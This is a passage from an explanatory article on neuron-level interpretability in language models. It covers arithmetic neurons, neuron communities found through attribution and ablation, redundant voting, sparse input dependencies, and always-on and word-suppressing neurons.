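Layer 18 is a gated MLP, so each neuron can match two numbers separately, one with its gate row and the other with its up row. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons do this. For instance, the gate of neuron 8887 activates when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up row responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. On ordinary addition problems, both rows of every neuron respond to both numbers.

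Feucht and colleagues suggest that multiplying the two scores helps the model combine the numbers. A standard identity shows how this could work:

cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B)

If A and B are the positions of two numbers on a circle, their product includes a term that depends on the sum. It also includes an unwanted term for the difference, but other neurons can cancel that, since sin A · sin B has the same difference term and the opposite sum term. (The identity ignores the effect of SiLU on the gate score.)

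The combined output of neurons with the same period points to the answer on the circle for that period. For 18 + 4, the period-10 neurons should point to 72 degrees, meaning the answer ends in 2. The two period-2 neurons indicate whether the answer is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only these two, some probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

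Someone reading trigger examples could easily miss a pattern such as "numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5", which is precise but hardly an everyday concept. Arora and colleagues found a good example of this problem when they traced addition in Llama. The attribution of neuron 10436 in layer 28 almost perfectly separates problems whose answer ends in 7 from all others, with an AUC of 0.990. The neuron's automatic description mentions years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about US presidents. Both years end in 7, but the description presents this as a fact about dates. A model that relied on mentions of presidents would be bad at predicting when the neuron matters for arithmetic.

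### Six neurons for the word after "an"

All these experiments began with a task the researchers had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons first, then asked what each group does. For each of 10 million prompts, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest attributions for the next word, whether positive or negative. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into closely linked groups, or communities.

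They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. A community had to pass three tests, all based on the KL divergence between the model's original next-word probabilities and its altered ones:

- Removing the community gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing nearly all neurons in the same layers also gives at least 0.7.
- Keeping the community and removing nearly all other neurons in those layers gives at most 0.2.

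If the model was originally certain of a word, a KL divergence of 0.7 means the word's probability has fallen to 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to 82%. The test on whole layers is needed because any community would seem sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction. "Nearly all" allows for a few always-on neurons, which stay active when the others are removed.

The clearest community helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". Its main part consists of six neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts that end in "an":

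| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all but four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word's average probability was 0.57 before the removal, so a change of 0.42 is large. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with 75% probability. Without the community of neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", at 33%. Some fixed expressions, such as "to give you an example", barely depend on these neurons.

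Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing almost everything in their layers. The other neurons in those layers apparently push the model towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

The community is also specific to "an". It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in that word. This is much stronger evidence than a list of trigger examples, because it covers both what happens when the concept is present and where else the neurons matter. But "an" is a single token at the position being processed, which makes it about the easiest kind of concept to detect. The six neurons are also sufficient only within their own layers, because attention and the other 26 MLP layers were working normally throughout.

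### Redundant voting

On 100 of these prompts, Shilov and colleagues tried every combination of the six neurons, with the four always-on neurons active and all others in the six layers removed. The most influential neuron is number 11888 in layer 14:

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
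| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only the ones in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally to the same result, and the model can lose any one of them without harm. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, as with the two neurons whose sum is capped at 1. Google DeepMind's researchers ablated neurons one at a time to find those shared by several facts about Michael Jordan, so they could have missed some shared neurons because of redundancy.

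Other communities have less redundancy. One group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in a text, such as file names. Removing just one of its neurons, number 6134 in layer 23, raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How many predictions the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities and limited each to 128 neurons. The share of new prompts on which at least one passed the three tests depends on how much it has to explain:

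| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least one layer, with at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |

Even a community that passes gives only a partial explanation of the prediction. Under the loosest requirement, it accounts for what one of the 32 layers contributes.

Some of the coverage doesn't depend on having the right groups. In a smaller experiment, the communities covered 9.9% of prompts. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, the shuffled groups covered 2.9%. A group can pass because it contains one neuron that has a large effect by itself, so the 7-percentage-point difference is better evidence that neurons work together than the full 9.9%.

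The same experiment shows that how strongly a neuron activates on a text is a poor guide to its influence on the next word. When the search picked neurons by activation alone, without the gradient, coverage was 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups.

A language model sorted the communities by what they seem to do. Its labels may be too broad, but they give a rough picture:

| Apparent function | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
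|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or adjusting single words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |

Few communities deal with grammar, but each applies to many texts. Communities for topics such as football or abstract algebra, which are closer to what people usually mean by a concept, explain only a small share of predictions.

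The model's behaviour on the other 90% of prompts could depend on large numbers of neurons, or the search could have missed small groups. The search examined only the last token of each prompt, so it couldn't find mechanisms that work across several words. In each run, the algorithm also had to assign every neuron to one community, even if it takes part in several. Attribution also overlooks some neurons. Among the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest average attribution on addition problems, Shilov and colleagues found only 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had identified. For weekdays, they found 14 of 15.

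### Where a template gets its input

One can apply the same kind of test to a neuron's input. The match score adds up contributions from all earlier layers, and in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) asked how many of them a neuron needs. They scored each earlier neuron by

relevance = (w · v)² × variance of the earlier neuron's activation

where w is the template and v is the earlier neuron's output vector. They scored each coordinate of the attention layers' outputs in a similar way. An earlier neuron is relevant if its output vector aligns with the template, in either direction, and its activation varies a lot between texts. A neuron with a constant activation gets a score of zero, because it always adds the same amount.

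Knittel and Pfister kept the most relevant contributions and replaced the rest with their averages. In four sizes of GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, keeping 5% predicted when a neuron would be clearly active with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. Keeping a random 25% gave an AUC of 0.70 to 0.86. In the first layer, 1% was nearly enough, because the token's own embedding largely determines the match score.

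A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 possible inputs, so even 5% of them is more than 2,000. A list of a template's inputs would usually be too long for a person to read, although few of them are active on any one text and a better selection method might need fewer. The test also shows only that these inputs are sufficient. Others could carry the same information, as with the redundant neurons for "an".

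### Neurons without a clear trigger

Some influential neurons hardly fit the idea of a template. Shilov and colleagues found 17 always-on neurons, each among the five most influential in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in their circuits for every task, at many positions in the text, and excluded them from their analysis. Three of the four always-on neurons in the test of "an" are on both lists, although the two groups used different methods and versions of the model.

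A neuron that is active on nearly every text is a poor indicator of what the text contains. If its activation is always about the same, it works much like a constant added to the layer's output. If its activation varies, the size may carry information, but this would be hard to see from a list of trigger examples. The claim that six neurons are enough for "an" also needs qualifying, because the test kept four always-on neurons running alongside the six.

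Neurons that suppress a word are also hard to describe by what triggers them. One community consists of two neurons in layer 29 that suppress the word "fraction". After "we could conceivably give", the model gives "fractions" a probability of 21%, and removing the two neurons raises it to 74%. The texts on which such a community matters can be about unrelated subjects and may have in common only that the model would otherwise overestimate the same word. In that case, the templates detect a prediction that earlier layers have begun to make, as with the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze classify as depletion neurons.

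If a neuron adjusts the model's confidence, neither the examples that trigger it nor a list of the words it promotes would reveal what it does. Earlier work cited by Shilov and colleagues also describes neurons of this type. Ablation can still detect such a neuron's effect if the researcher measures the probabilities of all possible next words, not only which word is most likely.
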